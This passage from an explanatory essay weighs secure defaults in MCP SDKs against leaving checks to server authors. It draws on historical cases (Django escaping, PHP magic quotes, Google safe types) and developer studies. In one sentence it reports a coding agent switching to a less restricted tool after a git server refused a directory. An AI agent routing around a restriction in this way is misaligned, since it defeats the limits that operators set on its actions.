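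The alert also includes an example of a library function that leaves a security check to the developer. For a program that creates a folder with a user-supplied name, it recommends Python's `os.mkdir()` over running a command. This avoids the shell, but the alert adds in a footnote that developers should make sure the name can't cause path traversal. The developer therefore still has to decide where the program may create folders.

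### What the NSA adds for MCP

The NSA's 2026 paper on MCP concludes that secure-by-default behaviour "must be enforced" through rigorous implementation, proper coding practices, clearer specifications and robust validation tools. None of these is specifically an SDK default, and the first two depend on authors.

The same paper gives a good reason not to depend on authors alone. Open-source MCP frameworks let developers deploy a server quickly without fully understanding the security implications. The NSA's example is a weather server deployed without restrictions and later repurposed to process sensitive data about people at a location. The original author may have been right that a weather lookup needed few checks, but a default check in the library would still be in place when the server's purpose changed.

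*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA, the NSA and three other agencies, recommends applying established security principles to AI agents. These include defence in depth, which means overlapping protections so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. The guidance doesn't discuss SDKs specifically, but it therefore supports checks in both the SDK and the author's code.

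Defaults also matter because developers copy them. Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, compares MCP with UPnP, a family of protocols that lets household devices find and control each other automatically. UPnP's designers assumed the local network was safe. When devices proved reachable from outside, many security-conscious operators disabled it, but most people left it on. Stanley also cites OAuth, which had risky patterns in its early years. Its community later wrote stricter profiles and tests that let buyers distinguish safe implementations from ones that merely claimed support.

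These two histories don't show how much of the difference came from defaults, since OAuth runs on services that companies update and UPnP runs on devices that people rarely update. But Stanley's proposal to turn recurring flaws into conformance tests would be easy to apply to MCP, because the project already tests its top-tier SDKs and could add a resource request containing `..` to those tests.

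### The case for leaving checks to authors

The SDK usually has no information about what a value is for. The string `-5` could be a number for a calculator, a search term, or a `git log` option that limits the output to five entries. An author who knows which tool will receive the value can write a precise check, but a single check for all three must either accept the string or break at least one of the tools.

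Blocking valid input can cause problems beyond the failed call. Authors who can't see why a request failed may turn the check off completely, and a coding agent may switch to a less restricted tool, as CleverThis found when its git server refused a directory. A new check can also break a server that worked for years, so its author may stay on the old version and miss other security fixes.

A mistake in a shared check also spreads to the applications that use the library. When LangChain's `dumps` function failed to escape a marker, the flaw reached applications whose developers had never called the function. If every author wrote their own version, some would make worse mistakes, but an attacker would have to find them one by one. Maintainers can, however, fix a shared mistake in a single release.

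The hardest objection to assess is that a partial default could give authors false confidence, leading them to leave out checks it doesn't replace. The default would then protect some servers and make others less secure.

### Fail-safe defaults

Supporters of secure defaults often cite *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses all access except what someone has explicitly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in.

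The reason for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block a legitimate request, and someone complains, whereas a mechanism that looks for forbidden requests tends to fail by letting one through, which nobody notices in normal use.

In the Python SDK, `safe_join` works by permission, while the string checks on resource addresses work by exclusion. The string checks are therefore a default, but not a fail-safe one in the 1975 sense.

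Other principles in the list limit what an SDK should enforce. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object. An SDK can check every tool call but not every file the author's code opens, so only the operating system can meet this requirement for files. Under "least common mechanism", designers should minimize the machinery that all users share, because everyone has to trust it. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer putting a function in a library to building it into the operating system's core, because dissatisfied users can replace the library version. This favours an SDK default with an opt-out over a rule that no author can avoid.

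An opt-out is consistent with the paper's remark that protections people can deliberately bypass have little value, because that remark is about attackers. A server author can switch off the path checks, but a model can't unless the author exposes the setting as a tool argument.

Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that concentrating too narrowly on protection mechanisms could cause false confidence. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a closer look but may still be sound.

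### The end-to-end argument

The best-known argument for leaving functions to applications comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file between two computers. The network can lose or damage data, but so can either computer's disk, memory or software. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats.

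In their solution, the program reads the finished copy back from the second computer's disk, calculates a checksum (a short value that changes if the data changes) and compares it with the original's. If they differ, the program tries again. This check catches damage from any of the sources. With it, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't make the result more correct. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that a lower layer can't fully provide a function that needs the application's knowledge, though an incomplete version may improve performance.

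Once a function checks that a file path stays inside the allowed directory, the SDK's string checks on that path mostly just reject some bad requests a little earlier.

But the argument assumes that the application makes the final check. If a server's author leaves it out, the SDK's partial check may be the only one. Saltzer and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of encryption. An application that needs secrecy should encrypt its own data, which makes network encryption redundant for that purpose, but the network might still encrypt everything as "one more firewall" against a misbehaving user or program. A default path check similarly guards against a server author's carelessness.

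The paper also contains a real case of false confidence. A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added a checksum to each packet as it travelled between gateways, the computers that join networks together. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable and didn't check their files. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where the checksum gave no protection. The fault corrupted an operating system's source files, and the owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

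The per-packet checksum worked as designed, and removing it would have exposed the files to more kinds of damage. Programmers might then have written their own checks, but the case can't establish that. It does show that experienced programmers can mistake partial protection for complete protection, so an SDK with partial checks should state clearly what they don't cover.

In *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, Moors emphasizes trust as a criterion for where to put a function. This helps explain why the end-to-end argument is weaker for security than for file copying. A file's owner wants it to arrive intact and suffers if the copying program is badly written, but when the author of an MCP server is careless, the server's users suffer, and they usually can't inspect its code.

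### Automatic escaping in web frameworks

Web developers faced a similar choice in the 2000s. In cross-site scripting, an attacker submits text containing a script, and the website puts it into a page, where it runs in other visitors' browsers. The usual defence is escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text. Developers originally had to call an escaping function for every value, and a single omission could expose the whole site.

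Django, a Python web framework, made escaping automatic in its templates with version 1.0 in 2008, and Ruby on Rails did the same in version 3 in 2010. In Django, a developer has to mark the exceptions:

```html
<h1>{{ title }}</h1>        <!-- escaped automatically -->
<h1>{{ title|safe }}</h1>   <!-- inserted unchanged -->
```

Escaping by default works well in templates because they produce HTML, so the framework can escape each value to suit the way a browser will read it. The framework escapes a title when it is used and leaves the stored copy unchanged. An ordinary title such as `Pumps < 200 watts` displays correctly, so most developers have no reason to switch escaping off.

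The protection is still incomplete. If a page inserts a web address supplied by a user into a link, an address that begins with `javascript:` can run a script without containing any character that Django escapes. Django's basic escaping is designed for HTML, but it treats a link the same way as a heading.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared nine versions of the same web application, which professional teams had written in Java, Perl and PHP for a programming contest. Automatic protections, such as those for managing sessions, appeared to prevent vulnerabilities, while protections that developers had to invoke themselves provided little value. The sample is small, and the teams were not randomly assigned to frameworks, so more careful teams might have chosen better ones. But the comparison holds the application's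 purpose constant, which none of the surveys of MCP servers does.

### Google's safe types

Google extended automatic escaping to the rest of the program. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) describes a system in which text that is safe to insert into a page has a different type from ordinary text. Functions that write to the page accept only the safe type, so the compiler rejects code that passes them an ordinary string. Developers can get the safe type from an escaping function, a template or another approved builder.

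Some programs need an exception, for example to display HTML that an older system has already cleaned. Google provides a conversion for this, but its security engineers review each use, so they can concentrate on a few conversions instead of reading every line of code that produces a page.

Kern reports that cross-site scripting flaws fell sharply in the Google applications that adopted this approach. This is Google's account of its own software, without a control group, but the result is credible because when a developer forgets about security, the program fails to compile instead of running with a vulnerability.

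An SDK could copy the types, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions in which they worked at Google. Google can apply one set of compiler rules to all its own code and require a review before anyone uses an exception. The maintainers of an MCP SDK have no authority over independent authors, and nobody has to review a call to `mark_safe` or its equivalent in a hobby project. Python also runs programs without checking their types, so developers have to install a separate tool to do it.

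### PHP's magic quotes

PHP, a language widely used for websites, shows how an automatic protection can fail. Its "magic quotes" feature, once on by default, put a backslash before every quotation mark and backslash in the data visitors submitted. It was meant to stop SQL injection, in which a visitor's text ends a quoted value early and becomes part of a database command.

The feature ran when data arrived, before PHP could know what the program would do with it:

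| What the program did with `O'Brien` | Result |
|---|---|
| Put it between quotes in a database command | Usually worked as intended |
| Sent it in an email | The reader saw `O\'Brien` |
| Escaped it again before storing it | The database stored `O\'Brien` |

Magic quotes also didn't stop attacks that didn't need a quotation mark. If a program inserted a record number into a database command without quotes, a visitor could submit `1 OR 1=1`. Magic quotes left this input unchanged, and the database would select every record.

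Server operators could turn off PHP's magic quotes feature, so the same program might be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another. Developers who wanted their programs to work everywhere had to detect the setting and undo its escaping. PHP's maintainers deprecated magic quotes in version 5.3 in 2009 and removed the feature in version 5.4 in 2012. Programs that had relied on it lost that protection when their operators upgraded.

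Magic quotes and Django's escaping both protected developers who did nothing, but Django escapes a value where the program uses it, while magic quotes escaped it where it arrived. For MCP, the Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends separating the two stages by validating input against allowlists at every trust boundary, then encoding output for the system that will interpret it, such as a database, a shell or a web page.

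The Python SDK's path checks run when input arrives, as PHP's magic quotes did. They avoid the worst effects of magic quotes because they reject values instead of altering them, and they apply only to resource addresses, which often become file paths. Applying the checks to every text argument of every tool would repeat more of PHP's mistake.

### Experiments with programmers

Controlled studies can separate the effect of a library from the skill of the people who choose it. For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues recruited 256 Python developers from GitHub and assigned each of them one of five encryption libraries. The developers attempted common tasks, such as encrypting data, and the researchers assessed whether the code worked and was secure.

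Libraries designed for simplicity had security benefits because they gave developers fewer decisions to make, and so fewer chances to choose insecure settings. But poor documentation and missing features, such as secure storage for keys, caused trouble even for developers with a simplified library. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure.

These results support defaults most strongly for choices that have the same right answer in nearly every program. A library can select a sound encryption method without knowing what the data is. The right place to keep the key depends more on the application, as does the permitted directory for `safe_join`. The 20% figure also counts against relying on authors to know when they need help, because a developer who thinks the code is secure has no reason to look for a helper function.

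For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to program a website's registration system. Half used a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords securely, and half had to write their own. The researchers told half of each group that secure storage mattered. None of the ten students who weren't told this stored the passwords securely, although five of them had the function available.

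This was a small study of students, who may assume that an exercise doesn't need real security. Professionals under deadlines may assume the same about a prototype. The study and Finifter and Wagner's comparison together suggest that a helper such as `safe_join` will mainly protect servers whose authors are already thinking about path traversal.

### How much false confidence would cancel a default

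An invented example compares the benefit of a default with the harm from false confidence. Suppose 10,000 servers each have one route by which a client can request a file, and 20% of authors omit the necessary check. This leaves 2,000 servers exposed.

The SDK then adds a default that fully protects the routes it covers, which are 70% of the total. Five percent of the authors whose routes it covers turn it off. If authors otherwise behave as before, the default protects 66.5% of the 2,000 exposed servers (70% × 95%) and leaves 670 exposed.

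Now suppose that the default makes authors less careful, both on the routes it covers and on those it doesn't:

| Situation | Authors who omit the check | Exposed on covered routes | Exposed on other routes | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 20% | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Default, authors as careful as before | 20% | 70 | 600 | 670 |
| Default, twice as many omissions | 40% | 140 | 1,200 | 1,340 |
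| Default, three times as many omissions | 60% | 210 | 1,800 | 2,010 |

The default would reduce the total number of exposed servers unless the omission rate rose from 20% to almost 60%. If the rate doubled to 40%, the total would still fall by a third, but the number of exposed servers on uncovered routes would double from 600 to 1,200. If those routes are tools, as in the Python SDK, the added risk falls on the inputs that a model controls most directly.

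The result is sensitive to coverage. For *N* servers, an omission rate *m*, coverage *c* and an opt-out rate *d*, the number exposed is:

*N* × *m* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *d*))

If the default covered only 30% of routes and authors stayed as careful as before, 1,430 servers would still be exposed. An omission rate of about 28% would cancel the benefit. A narrow default therefore becomes harmful at a much lower level of false confidence than a broad one.

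The example also assumes that careful and careless authors turn the default off equally often. If 20% of the authors who would omit the check turn off the default, 880 servers remain exposed instead of 670. Nobody has measured these rates for MCP, and the example leaves out the harm done by refusing valid requests. It also counts all exposed servers equally, though exposing medical records does more harm than exposing pump manuals.

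### Which checks a library can make

The examples from older software suggest asking what fact a check needs, and who has it:

| Check | Fact it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A number of results is an integer | The declared type | The SDK, from the function's declaration |
| A local server accepts connections only from the same machine | The address on which it listens | The SDK, which opens the connection |
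| A path stays inside a directory | Which directory | The author |
| A web request avoids a company's internal systems | Whether the tool is meant to reach them | The author or operator |
| A value can't become an option to git | Where it goes in the command | The author |
| A caller may use a particular shopping basket | Who owns the basket | The author's database |
| The user wanted this call | The conversation | The host |

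An SDK can enforce the checks on types and listening addresses by itself, with few valid uses to break. For a path, it could ask the author for the directory and do the rest. With a hypothetical `Inside` marker, the manuals server would declare:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def read_manual(path: Annotated[Path, Inside(MANUALS)]) -> str:
    """Return the text of one manual."""
    return path.read_text()
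```

The SDK would resolve the path and confirm that it is inside `MANUALS` before calling the function. If an author declared a `Path` parameter without specifying a directory, the SDK could prevent the server from starting. The author would then learn about the problem during development. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted failures to be early and visible in this way.

This is weaker than Google's system because an author can still declare `path: str` and pass the string to Python's `open()`. Google controlled the functions that wrote to the page, but an MCP SDK doesn't control the functions that open files. The SDK's developers therefore can't make the safe declaration compulsory, though they can make it as short as the unsafe one and use it in every tutorial.

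Web requests are similar. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach, such as an internal service that hands out cloud credentials. Stanley describes a report of this flaw in a Microsoft server that converts web pages to text. Public standards define the private address ranges, so an SDK could supply a fetching function that refuses them unless the author or operator lists an exception. As with files, the function would protect only the authors who used it.

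Authors can also simplify checks by giving each tool a single purpose, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The SDK can then check more of the remaining values by type. For the shopping basket, the SDK can pass the caller's verified identity to the author's function, but the function has to look up who owns the basket.
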